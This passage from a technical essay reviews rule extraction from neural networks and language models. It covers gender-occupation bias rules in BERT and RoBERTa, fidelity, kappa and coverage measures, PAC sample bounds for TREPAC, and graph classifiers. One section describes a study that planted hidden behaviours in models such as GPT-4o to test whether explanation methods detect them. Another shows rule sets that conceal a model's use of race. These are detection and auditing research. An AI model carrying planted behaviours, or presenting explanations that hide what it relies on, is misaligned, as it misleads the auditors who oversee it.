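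4. Suppose that it has found "if female and lawyer, contradiction" in the same way, and then a batch contains a female lawyer from Australia for whom the model prefers "She". The rule is now false. The algorithm weakens it by adding as a conclusion whatever all accepted female lawyers have in common. After a few more Australian cases from different periods, the rule is "if female and lawyer, then Australia".

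Blum and colleagues ran the extraction ten times for each model, with a limit of 50, 100 or 200 equivalence queries. With 200, they found five rules in all ten runs for all four models:

- if nurse and male, contradiction;
- if priest and female, contradiction;
- if mathematician and female, contradiction;
- if footballer and female, contradiction;
- if banker and female, contradiction.

The first means that the model never prefers "He" for a nurse, whatever the period and place. The other five occupations gave a less uniform picture. The table restates the rules that turned up in at least seven of the ten runs with 200 queries. (The periods differ slightly from those in the probing example.)

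| Occupation | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | never "she" | "she" only in Australia | never "she" | never "she" |
| Diplomat | never "she" | never "she" | never "she" | "she" only in Oceania |
| Dancer | never "he" in Europe, North America or South America | never "he" | never "he" in Africa or Oceania | never "he" |
| Singer | no rule | never "he" | never "she" if born 1951–1970 | never "he" if born 1951–1970 |
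| Fashion designer | never "she" if born 1875–1951 | "he" only if born before 1875 and in the Americas | never "he" in Australia | never "he" |

In the two base models, nursing is the only occupation with a general rule against men. Dancers, singers and fashion designers also leaned female in the probing, but a general rule has to hold for every combination of period and place. For dancers there are 60 combinations, counting "unknown" as a value of each, and "If dancer and male, contradiction" is true only if "She" scores higher than "He" in all 60 sentences. BERT-base even yielded two rules against women for fashion designers, so someone who saw only the rules would conclude that this model associates fashion design with men.

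In the base models, every occupation that leaned male produced a rule against women, even where the lean was slight. Blum and colleagues infer that bias against women is more common in these models than bias against men. The rules are weak evidence for this, though it may be true, because a general preference for "he" would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model favors "he" by 20 points when the sentence gives no occupation. An occupation that adds 10 points towards "he" widens the lead to 30, which is probably enough to keep "he" ahead in every period and place. An occupation that shifts the balance by 30 points towards "she" puts "she" ahead by only 10, and some periods or places will reverse that. The rule set would then include the 10-point association and omit the 30-point one.

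### The Horn envelope

The rule language causes a second loss, which would occur even if the model were certain of every answer. The algorithm aims for the Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that the target formula implies, but for some targets this envelope is empty.

With two features, p and q, the target "p or q" allows three of the four possible cases (p alone, q alone, and both) and forbids the case with neither. If a set of Horn rules allows two cases, it also allows the case that has only the features those two share. For example, if two cases obey the rule "if a and b, then c" and share a and b, both must have c. They therefore share c as well, so the case with only their shared features also obeys the rule. The cases p alone and q alone share no features, so Horn rules that allow both must also allow the case with neither. The envelope therefore allows all four cases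 and contains no rules. It agrees with the target on three of the four cases, a fidelity of 75 percent, but doesn't capture how p and q are related.

The loss is usually less drastic when features come in groups, as they do in the gender experiment. A model might prefer "he" for dancers born before 1875 and for dancers from Asia, and "she" for all other dancers. One sentence describes this pattern: if the model prefers "he" for a dancer, the dancer was born before 1875 or comes from Asia. This is not a Horn rule because its conclusion is a disjunction. The envelope replaces it with twelve narrower rules. Eight have the form "if dancer, male and Europe, then born before 1875", one for each place other than Asia. The other four have the form "if dancer, male and born after 1970, then Asia", one for each later period. Together they exclude every case they should except the male dancer of unknown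 period and place. Very little fidelity is lost, but a reader would have to reconstruct the pattern from twelve rules.

The classic algorithm for learning Horn rules, which Angluin, Frazier and Pitt published in 1992, may never finish if the target is not a set of Horn rules. The disjunction "p or q" is such a target, and it forbids only the case with neither feature. When given that case, the algorithm can respond with the rules "always p", "always q" and "contradiction". It then drops the last two when given the case with p alone and the first when given the case with q alone, which leaves no rules. If the forbidden case comes up again, the cycle repeats.

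Blum and colleagues' version breaks the cycle by checking whether a forbidden case is exactly what the accepted cases have in common. If it is, no Horn rule can exclude it, so the algorithm stores a disjunction that does and continues. When it finishes, it returns only the Horn rules and drops the disjunctions, although the method doesn't require dropping them. Blum and colleagues point out that with a stricter stopping test, the Horn rules and the disjunctions together reproduce the target exactly.

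The number of equivalence queries is at most (2n + 1)(r + k), where n is the number of features, r is the number of rules in the envelope, and k is the number of forbidden cases that Horn rules can't exclude. With 26 features, ten rules and no such cases, the bound is 530. This is a worst case, but it is well above the 200 queries that Blum and colleagues allowed. Many of the narrower rules in the table appeared only when they raised the limit from 100 to 200. In general, k can grow exponentially with the number of features. Blum and colleagues prove that learning Horn envelopes efficiently is at least as hard as learning arbitrary formulas efficiently, which researchers regard as intractable.

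### Are the rules worth the trouble?

Blum and colleagues argue that a computer can reason quickly with Horn rules, and that their method searches several attributes at once, so nobody has to decide in advance which combinations to examine. The second argument is better, because speed hardly matters with about a dozen short rules for each model. One extracted rule is that BERT-large prefers "she" for lawyers only in Australia. An average over all lawyers would conceal this, and a researcher might never have thought to look for it.

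In this experiment, however, thorough probing would have found it too. Six periods, ten places and eleven occupations, counting "unknown" as a value of each, make only 660 sentences. Running a model on all of them should take minutes and would give all the probabilities and an exact answer to every equivalence query. A single extraction run with 200 queries took 12 hours on average for BERT-base and nearly 16 for RoBERTa-large. The extraction results for gender and occupation matched the probing results, and Ozaki and colleagues later obtained consistent results by extracting decision trees from the same models.

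Querying makes more sense when there are too many combinations to list. Adding three attributes, each with ten values plus "unknown", would raise the number of sentences to 878,460. Even then, saving the two probabilities behind each "yes" or "no" would take almost no extra effort.

Rules and probing depend equally on the template. For nurses, "whatever the period and place" covers only 60 sentences, and people write about nurses in many other ways. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, tested how much the surrounding text matters in five newer models, including GPT OSS 20B and Gemma 3. They had the models choose a masculine or feminine pronoun to fill 360 templates such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair". They then put another sentence in front, in which a pronoun revealed the customer's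 gender. The added sentence contained no information about the mechanic, yet it changed the choice of pronoun for the mechanic in all five models, and a feminine pronoun in it generally made "she" more likely.

The choices of four of the five models correlated with people's ratings of how female each role is, but adding the sentence removed the correlation in most cases. In 19 to 52 percent of the template pairs, depending on the model, Kumar and colleagues could not explain the effect as a fixed preference shifted by the added pronoun. A rule like "if the role is mechanic, choose 'he'" could therefore hold for every sentence in one template and fail when the text also mentions a customer.

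GPT OSS 20B comes close to the first imagined model. Without the added sentence, its probabilities of a feminine pronoun clustered around 50 percent. Thresholding them would sort the templates about equally into "he" and "she", often because of tiny differences in probability.

### Newer models

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) includes what amounts to a yes-or-no table for ten models. The table lists each model's most likely choice among "he", "she" and "they" for 60 occupations, without the probabilities. For OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the most likely pronoun is "he" for all 60, including nurses and receptionists. For the 7B model from the same family, it is "she" for 55 of them and "he" only for carpenters, electricians, mechanics, paramedics and plumbers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it is "he" for everyone except nurses.

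A rule set for OLMo 2 1B would consist of a single default, "he", with no mention of occupation. That would not show that occupation has no effect on the model. Nine of the ten models rank "she" above "he" for nurses, so OLMo 2 1B probably also gives "she" a higher probability for nurses than for carpenters, but not one high enough to change the answer.

Trinley and colleagues also studied texts that state a person's pronoun and then mention someone else with a different one. They considered three simple rules a model might follow: reuse the person's stated pronoun, reuse the most recent pronoun, or use the stereotypical one. No single rule explained the models' answers, but a mixture of the three accounted for 91 to 99.5 percent of them.

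Measuring the size of a preference shows more than a yes-or-no rule does. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), which covers 22 language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash used "she" in over 45 percent of completions for occupations stereotyped as female, and "he" in under 4 percent. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed OLMo 3 7B through its training. The model wrote 9,600 short stories about workers from prompts that gave only the person's occupation and whether they had a degree, and a second model classified the gender each worker was given. This classifier was right 90.5 percent of the time on stories whose prompts had stated the gender.

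The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the probability of a female character divided by the probability of a male one. The odds for nurses were 7.4 times those for artists, and the odds for carpenters were 0.006 times those for artists. The later training stages, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, multiplied the odds by 3.14 overall.

To see what a threshold would do to these figures, suppose that the model made 80 percent of artists female before the later stages. (This starting point is invented, but the odds ratios are real.)

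| Occupation | Odds relative to artist | Female before later training | Answer at threshold 0.5 | Female after later training | Answer at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 7.40 | 97% | she | 99% | she |
| Doctor | 1.10 | 81% | she | 93% | she |
| Engineer | 0.23 | 48% | he | 74% | she |
| Programmer | 0.14 | 36% | he | 64% | she |
| Mechanic | 0.016 | 6% | he | 17% | he |
| Carpenter | 0.006 | 2% | he | 7% | he |

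The gap between the probabilities for nurses and engineers fell from 49 points to 25 over the later stages of training. Yes-or-no rules would give the two occupations opposite values before those stages and the same value afterwards, wrongly suggesting that training had removed the stereotype about engineers. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that training made female characters more common across occupations but left the occupational stereotypes in place.

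Some recent work extracts rules for other behaviour in language models, but it has the same problem. Friedman and colleagues describe signals inside GPT-2 small that vary in strength, but they tested only whether the rules could predict if a signal was on or off. For each signal, they used the 100 passages where it was strongest as "on" examples and 100 passages where it was zero as "off" examples. About 100 rules were enough to describe most signals well by this measure. The test left out passages where a signal was weakly active, which a yes-or-no description is most likely to get wrong. They also found words that tend to weaken a signal, but an on-or-off rule can capture this effect only when the signal disappears completely.

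Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, kept the output as a number. The method, RuleSHAP, has a model rate thousands of topics on 11 properties, such as how common or how positive they are. It then measures the model's explanations of those topics, for instance by length, and looks for rules that link the ratings to the measurements. Each rule has a weight that reflects how much it changes the measurement.

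To check RuleSHAP's rules, Sovrano planted behaviours in five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, by adding instructions for certain topics. One instruction called for several paragraphs if a topic was uncommon but fairly positive. RuleSHAP's top-ranked rule matched the planted condition exactly in 57 percent of cases on average, compared with 31 percent for RuleFit, an older method, and none for ordinary decision trees. These are respectable results for a hard task, although RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model. But the planted behaviours were if-then instructions with sharp cut-offs, so there was an exact rule to find. A model that uses "she" for nurses 51 percent of the time has no such rule, and this test doesn't measure how well RuleSHAP would describe its behaviour.

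## How fidelity is measured and what it leaves out

Researchers usually judge an extracted rule set by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes this as

fidelity = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ N(x)),

where R(x) is the rule set's output for an input x, N(x) is the network's output, and P is the probability that the two differ when x comes from a stated set of inputs, usually a batch of test examples. The formula compares only final answers, which is why the two imagined pronoun models could share one rule set with perfect fidelity.

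In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed judging rules by their fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy has the same formula as fidelity, with the true answer in place of the network's output. If there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the two is right wherever the rules and the network disagree. Their accuracies can therefore differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree. For example, if a network is right 90 percent of the time, rules with 97 percent fidelity to it must be right between 87 and 93 percent of the time.

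Similar accuracy does not imply high fidelity. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time can disagree on as many as 20 percent of inputs if they make their mistakes on different inputs. Matching the network's error rate, as the M-of-N rules for DNA did, is therefore weak evidence that the rules describe the network.

Zhou points out that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. If the network refuses a loan applicant who would have repaid, and the rules approve her, changing the rules to copy the refusal raises their fidelity but lowers their accuracy. At 100 percent fidelity, the rules repeat every mistake the network makes. Zhou's solution is to choose between the two goals according to what the rules are for. Someone who trains a network only to get an accurate, readable classifier can ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to understand the network can ignore accuracy, and should worry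 if the rules outperform the network, because they then fail to describe some of its errors.

An extracted model can also have high fidelity and still miss whatever made the network worth using. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear formulas to the output of networks that predict a number. In several tasks, the formula followed the network closely but predicted the true values less accurately than the network did, and in some cases less accurately than a linear formula fitted directly to the data.

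### Precision, recall and chance agreement

Suppose a network refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants. The rule set "accept everyone" agrees with it on the other 950, so its fidelity is 95 percent, although it predicts none of the refusals. A more useful rule set predicts 40 of the 50 refusals but also refuses 20 applicants whom the network accepts. It disagrees with the network on 30 applicants, so its fidelity is 97 percent.

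| Measure | "Accept everyone" | Rules that predict refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 95% | 97% |
| Recall: share of the network's refusals that the rules find | 0% | 80% (40 of 50) |
| Precision: share of predicted refusals that are real | undefined | 67% (40 of 60) |
| Cohen's kappa: agreement beyond chance | 0 | 0.71 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Its formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Here the network refuses 5 percent of applicants and the rules refuse 6 percent. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both refuse 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3 percent of applicants and both accept 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3 percent, so they would agree on 89.6 percent. The observed agreement is 97 percent, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.71.

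Each figure suits a different user. An applicant whom the rules mark for refusal can use precision, which puts the chance that the network refuses her at two in three. An auditor who wants to know what kinds of people the network turns away needs recall, because the rules don't help explain the ten refusals they miss. Kappa helps to compare rule sets for networks with very different refusal rates. Fidelity gives the overall rate of wrong predictions, which matters most when both kinds of error are equally serious.

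*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) proposes a similar correction with a more transparent baseline. It defines skill as 1 − (disagreement of the surrogate / disagreement of a simple reference predictor). With "accept everyone" as the reference, the skill of the rules is 1 − 30/50 = 0.4. Kappa is higher, at 1 − 30/104 = 0.71, because it uses a weaker baseline, the 104 disagreements that chance would produce. The rules therefore go 71 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, but accepting everyone already goes about half of the way.

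Another remedy for lopsided data is to calculate fidelity separately for each of the network's answers. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists this as one variant. In the example, fidelity is 80 percent for refusals and 97.9 percent for approvals. One can also calculate it separately for each demographic group.

Fidelity can be misleading when most cases belong to one class, as is common in medical data. In the second breast cancer task that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used to test ECLAIRE, 91.3 percent of patients belong to one class. The four extraction methods they compared had fidelities of 89.3 or 89.4 percent. If the network predicts the common class about as often as it occurs, a rule that always predicts that class would have a fidelity of about 91 percent, higher than all four methods. The researchers instead use the AUC, which measures how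 well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, with 50 percent equal to chance. It ranged from 72.5 percent for the plain tree to 77.4 percent for ECLAIRE, and they infer that ECLAIRE's rules have higher fidelity. But they calculated the AUC from the patients' true classes, so it is evidence about accuracy rather than fidelity.

Precision and recall also apply to single rules. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) extracts rules whose conditions concern a network's hidden units. Under one rule, the network correctly recognises a handwritten 2 whenever 15 particular units are on or off in a certain pattern. The rule had no exceptions in the training images, but its precision on new images was 94.66 percent, so it is not strictly true. Its recall on the new images was 18.44 percent. Because it missed more than four-fifths of the correctly recognised 2s, it can describe only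 one of several ways in which the network arrives at that answer.

### Coverage, consistency and readability

The coverage of a rule set is the share of inputs that meet the conditions of at least one rule. A default answer can hide low coverage. If the refusal rules in the example end with "otherwise accept", they give an answer for all 1,000 applicants, but only 60 meet the conditions of a refusal rule. The only reason given for accepting the other 940 is that no refusal rule applies to them.

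*Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that writes a rule for each training example and then keeps enough rules to cover all the examples. To save time, the method can ignore a random share of the features and cut-offs at each step. When it ignored 99 percent of them on a radar dataset, fidelity hardly changed, but coverage of the test data fell from over 95 percent to 40.9 percent.

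The way a method settles conflicts between rules can also inflate fidelity. When an input meets the conditions of rules with different answers, Bologna and colleagues keep the rules that match the model's answer and discard the rest. Conflicts between rules therefore never count as disagreements with the model, and resolving them requires running the model. Because of this, their fidelities of over 99 percent on several datasets are less impressive than they look, though it is unclear by how much. They also report a more useful measure, which is accuracy on the inputs where the rules and the model agree. For handwritten digits and facial expressions, it was higher than the model's overall accuracy, so a disagreement is a sign that the model may be wrong.

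"Consistency" has two meanings in this field. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle call rules consistent if the rules extracted after a new training session give the same classifications. Wurm calls a rule set consistent if some network could satisfy every rule in it. The rules "if income is above €30,000, approve" and "if debts are above €10,000, refuse" are inconsistent in Wurm's sense, because no network can both approve and refuse an applicant who meets both conditions.

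Wurm also calls a rule set exhaustive if it never leaves more than one output open for an input. The three approval rules for the lending network are consistent, but they are not exhaustive without a default. Both properties depend only on the rule set, so a rule set that reverses every answer of the network can be consistent and exhaustive and have a fidelity of zero.

Wurm proves that a finite set of ordinary if-then rules can completely determine the exact numerical output of a ReLU network only if that output is the same for every input. Wherever the output varies, one can alter the network slightly without breaking any of the rules. This result does not apply to yes-or-no answers, which is one reason to threshold the output before extracting rules.

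Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. This is crude, but enough to identify the worst cases. For example, Bologna and colleagues extracted rules with over 99 percent fidelity from a network that detects cracks in photographs of buildings. There were 1,104 rules with an average of 14 conditions each, and every condition concerned the brightness of a single pixel.

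### How fidelity depends on the inputs

A hypothetical network approves applicants who have savings and ignores everything else. One rule set is "if savings, approve; otherwise refuse", and another is "if owns home, approve; otherwise refuse". Among real applicants, savings and home ownership nearly always go together.

| Savings | Owns home | Network | Savings rule | Home rule | Real applicants | Balanced test |
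|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | approve | approve | approve | 490 | 250 |
| yes | no | approve | approve | refuse | 10 | 250 |
| no | yes | refuse | refuse | approve | 10 | 250 |
| no | no | refuse | refuse | refuse | 490 | 250 |

The savings rule has perfect fidelity on any set of applicants. The home rule has a fidelity of 98 percent on real applicants and 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of each kind. It is wrong about everyone who has only a home or only savings and right about everyone else, so its fidelity depends entirely on the share of such people in the test. A random sample of 100 real applicants has about one chance in eight of including none of them, and the home rule would then have perfect fidelity too.

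Overall fidelity is an average of the fidelity in each region of the inputs, weighted by the share of test inputs that fall there. Burger shows that poor fidelity in a small region can have little effect on this average. He trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 points where it was almost undecided. To explain the network's output at each one, he fitted a surrogate around it, in this case a weighted sum turned into a probability instead of a rule set. The surrogates' average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood, but only 0.258 close to the chosen points. With the bell-shaped spread of test inputs that he used, only about 4 percent fall that close, so the poor result there barely affected the total.

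Testing rules on every conceivable combination of features would include many combinations that are impossible. Burger created artificial people by adding random noise to five numerical features in census records, and 72.86 percent of them broke a physical constraint, for example by having a negative capital gain. Most people have neither capital gains nor capital losses, and noise around zero is negative half the time, so about three-quarters of the artificial people get at least one negative value. With noise that preserved the correlations between the features, 73.20 percent broke a constraint. Resampling real records avoids impossible people, but combinations that are possible and rare, such as savings without a home, stay rare.

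The right test inputs depend on what the rules will be used for. If they will be used to predict the network's decisions about next month's applicants, the test inputs should resemble those applicants. If they will be used to predict what would happen if an applicant bought a home, or if the bank expanded into a city where most people rent, the test inputs must include people with savings and no home. Readers can't tell whether a fidelity figure applies to either use without a description of the test inputs.

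### Agreement in output and agreement in mechanism

The home rule names the wrong feature and still agrees with the network 98 percent of the time. This is an instance of a general argument that fidelity does not show which features a network uses:

1. Fidelity depends only on the outputs of the rules and the network for the test inputs.
2. If two features coincide in all of those inputs, a network that uses only one of them gives the same outputs as a network that uses only the other.
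3. Any rule set therefore has the same fidelity to both networks.
4. A score that is the same in both cases cannot show which case is real.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove that a rule can have perfect fidelity to a model without mentioning the forbidden feature the model uses. In their construction, two numerical features are always equal, and the model outputs "yes" when the forbidden one is at least zero. A rule that tests the permitted feature instead always gives the same output. Real features are seldom identical, but the result holds approximately when a readable set of rules can reconstruct the forbidden feature from the others.

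Their experiment shows how much this matters to people. They built a model that recommends whether to release defendants on bail, using race and gender but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates. The model was a set of readable rules, so some participants could judge it directly. They then produced three descriptions of the model, showed each of 41 law students either the model or one description, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

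| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

There were only about ten students per version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but it evidently did not help much.

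Rules can include irrelevant features even when those features aren't correlated with the relevant ones. In the artificial task that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used, only two of the ten features mattered, and the other eight were unrelated to them. DeepRED and REM-D produced rule sets with a fidelity of about 88 percent, but a large fraction of their rules contained conditions on those eight. An unnecessary condition makes a rule cover fewer cases without making it wrong, and other rules can cover the rest, so fidelity need not fall much.

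If the rules agree with the network on every possible combination of features, changing a feature changes the rules' answer exactly when it changes the network's. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this full equivalence from the usual agreement on a finite set of examples. Exact methods such as NN2Rules achieve equivalence for small networks, and weaker guarantees are available for larger ones. Equivalent rules show which features affect the network's answers, but not how the network computes those answers internally, since two networks with different weights can compute the same function.

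Many users don't care how the network reaches its decisions. A broker who wants to know which clients the bank will approve can use the home rule and be right 98 percent of the time. Someone who extracts rules to replace the network only needs them to work well, which is the first of Zhou's two aims. I find nothing wrong with either use as long as the inputs stay the same.

 

High fidelity on existing data is not enough when the associations in that data change, or when someone acts on the extracted rules. A refused applicant who bought a home because a rule favored homeowners would be refused again if the network relied on something else associated with owning a home.

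### Testing rules by changing features

The direct way to find out which features matter is to change one and keep the others fixed. If an applicant with neither savings nor a home acquires a home, the home rule switches to "approve" but the network still refuses. This single test shows that the rule doesn't match the network, which ordinary test data may not reveal.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether an open language model can stand in for a closed one. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds it gives one answer over the other. Then they deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed. They measured agreement between models by r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a linear relationship with the other's.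 The median r² across pairs of models was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions, so two models can agree fairly well on the answers while relying on different sentences.

Part of this gap comes from pooling the questions. Good models label true statements as true, and this agreement alone raises r². For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that share a correct answer. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models answered correctly, the gap reversed. It is safer to conclude that agreement on answers is a poor guide to agreement on reasons, in either direction.

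Attention is the set of internal weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of a text. The open models had very similar attention patterns, with a median r² of about 0.9, but these patterns predicted almost nothing about the effects of deleting a sentence. Examining attention therefore could not replace changing the inputs.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) combines several tests. It concerns models that classify the rows of a table, and it accepts a simple rule as a faithful description only if the rule passes four checks:

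- its scores correlate with the model's graded output at 0.85 or more;
- its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's;
- its kappa with the model is at least 0.8;
- it survives an intervention on the parts of the model that it does not mention.

If a rule describes the model's answer as a vote in one layer, the intervention evens out the attention in the other layers. This excludes rules that match the model only because of parts of the model they don't describe. The refusal rules in the earlier example, with a fidelity of 97 percent and a kappa of 0.71, would fail the third check.

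Interventions can also mislead, because removing a sentence or changing a record to give someone a home can produce an input unlike any in the training data. The network's response may then reflect the oddity of the input more than the importance of the feature.

### Rules for graph classifiers

Results from August 2026 show how much we can learn from a good fidelity score. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) extracted rules from classifiers that sort scientific papers by topic, using the words in each paper and in papers up to two citation links away. Each classifier is a graph neural network without the nonlinear steps, so each topic's score is a weighted sum over those words.

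For each paper, the method finds a minimal set of words that guarantees the classifier's answer even if any of the other words disappear. It turns these sets into yes-or-no conditions, such as "the set contains this word from a paper one link away", and reads the rules off a decision tree fitted to the classifier's answers. Cavalcante and Rocha compared these rules with those from LogicXGNN, an earlier method, and allowed both methods the same maximum tree depth.

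| Dataset | New method: fidelity | New method: rules | LogicXGNN: fidelity | LogicXGNN: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

The new method has higher fidelity on all three datasets with far fewer rules. Its rules are also somewhat shorter, averaging 8.05 conditions on Cora compared with 9.41. Its ten broadest rules cover 79.8 percent of the Cora papers, compared with 34.6 percent. Always predicting the largest of the seven topics can't explain the Cora result, because that topic accounts for only about 30 percent of the papers.

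However, the comparison favours the tree, because its inputs already partly contain the answer. The minimal set of words for a paper depends on which topic the classifier chose, so nobody can check a rule's conditions without running the classifier first. The procedure also drops every word that doesn't favour the chosen topic over at least one rival, so the remaining words point towards that topic. LogicXGNN has a harder task because its conditions depend on the classifier's internal signals and the pattern of links around a paper, but not on the final answer.

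The PubMed row warrants extra caution. Cavalcante and Rocha report that the classifier itself was 99.9 percent accurate, but published results for this kind of classifier on PubMed are usually closer to 80 percent. The data or the split may have made the task unusually easy.

The figures are even less informative about the associations that the classifier learned. A tree with 77 endpoints has 76 branching points, so the Cora rules can include at most 76 of the 4,299 possible conditions (1,433 words at three distances: the paper itself, one link away and two links away). Each branch uses the condition that best separates the papers reaching it, which need not involve the word with the strongest association. A word that slightly favours one topic in thousands of papers may therefore appear in no rule. Anyone can read the missing associations from this classifier's 10,031 weights, one for each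 combination of word and topic, but deeper networks have no such list.

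## What can be proved about a rule set's agreement with a network

A fidelity score from test examples does not by itself show how often the rules and the network disagree on other inputs. If the examples are drawn at random, one can calculate how likely they are to be misleading. This takes little computation but can never rule out all errors. Proving that a rule holds for every possible input would rule them out, but is often impractical.

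### Guarantees from random samples

Leslie Valiant introduced the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, or PAC learning, in 1984. An extraction method has a PAC guarantee if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a surrogate that disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Here δ is the risk that the random sample was unrepresentative. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, one can be 90 percent confident that fidelity is at least 80 percent, if future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample.

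To work out how large a sample this takes, let H be the set of all trees the method could return, let |H| be the number of trees in H, and suppose the returned tree agrees with the network on all m examples.

1. Call a tree bad if it disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of inputs. A bad tree agrees with the network on one random example with probability below 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so a bad tree agrees on all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
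3. There are at most |H| bad trees, so the probability that any of them agrees on all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. This is no more than δ if m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Ozaki and colleagues applied this to trees with three tests and 22 yes-or-no features, and put the number of such trees at 3²². The logarithm of 3²² is 24.17 and that of 1/0.1 is 2.30. Their sum divided by 0.2 is 132.4, and the published figure is 132 examples. (Strictly, one should round up, but step 2 is generous. With 0.8^m in place of e^(−0.2m), 119 examples are enough.)

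The formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs, and it includes only the logarithm of the number of trees. Adding three attributes with ten values each would have multiplied the number of sentences to test by 1,000, but it would have increased the required sample only to about 300.

There are at most 5 × 22³ × 2⁴ = 851,840 trees with three tests, because there are five possible shapes, 22 features for each test and two answers for each of the four leaves. The figure 3²², about 31 billion, is an overcount, which is harmless because it only makes the sample larger than necessary. But for trees with 18 tests, the same calculation gives about 4 × 10³⁸, far more than the 18²² (about 4 × 10²⁷) that Ozaki and colleagues used. Many of those trees give identical answers, so the number that matters is smaller, but Ozaki and colleagues don't show that it is below 18²².

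### The TREPAC experiment

Ozaki and colleagues based TREPAC, a method related to TREPAN, on this theory. The user chooses the maximum number of tests in the tree and the number k of errors to tolerate in the sample.

1. Draw the whole sample at random and have the network label it.
2. Start with a single leaf, and put it in a queue.
3. Take the next leaf from the queue and split it with the test that best separates the two answers.
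4. Put each new leaf in the queue if it misclassifies more than k/(maximum number of tests + 1) examples.
5. Stop when the queue is empty, the tree has reached its maximum size, or it makes at most k errors in total.

A tree with n tests has n + 1 leaves, so step 4 divides the tolerated errors equally among the leaves. Unlike TREPAN, TREPAC doesn't generate extra examples for branches that few examples reach. Ozaki and colleagues consider generating them a promising addition, but the guarantee requires examples from the original distribution, and the extra ones would not come from it.

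They tested TREPAC on the four BERT-family models and the sentence template from the Horn-rule experiment. Five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations gave 360 possible sentences. For each model they extracted trees with 3, 6, 10 and 18 tests, tolerating 0, 5, 10 or 15 errors, and ran each combination ten times.

The most common rule was "If nurse, 'she'", with a frequency of 0.50. The next most common rules predicted "he" for industrialists (0.18), footballers (0.16) and boxers (0.12), followed by rules predicting "she" for fashion designers and dancers (0.02 each). These six figures add up to 1, so they are probably shares of the listed rules, not of the trees. They show which occupations the trees used most often to separate "he" from "she", but not how strongly the models preferred either word.

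Only trees with 18 tests matched all four models on every example in the sample. The bound of 132 examples applies only to trees that make no errors on the sample, so it gave no guarantee for at least one model's three-test tree. Trees needed at least ten tests to make five or fewer errors for every model.

### Allowing errors in the sample

Ozaki and colleagues extended the bound to trees that make up to k errors on the sample. If a tree disagrees with the network on exactly a share ε of inputs, the probability that it makes at most k errors in m examples is the sum of

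C(m, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(m − j)

for j from 0 to k. The binomial coefficient C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the m examples are the errors.

The printed proof includes this coefficient in one line and drops it in the next, although it is about 3 × 10²⁴ for 282 examples and 15 errors. When solving for m, the proof also puts ε^k on the wrong side of a fraction, which has the opposite effect and makes the required sample much larger. Correcting only this second mistake would mean that a three-test tree needs just 41 examples to get the guarantee with 15 errors. That would be absurd, since a tree that is wrong on 15 of 41 examples probably has a fidelity well below 80 percent.

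The two slips nearly cancel out. One can check how nearly by calculating the sum exactly and multiplying it by the published count of trees. The result is an upper limit on the risk of getting a bad tree and should be at most 10 percent. The table shows this limit for samples with up to 15 errors.

| Tests in the tree | Printed sample size | Upper limit on the risk | Sample size needed for 10% | Sample size in the longer version |
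|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 282 | 5% | 279 | 349 |
| 6 | 358 | 35% | 365 | 425 |
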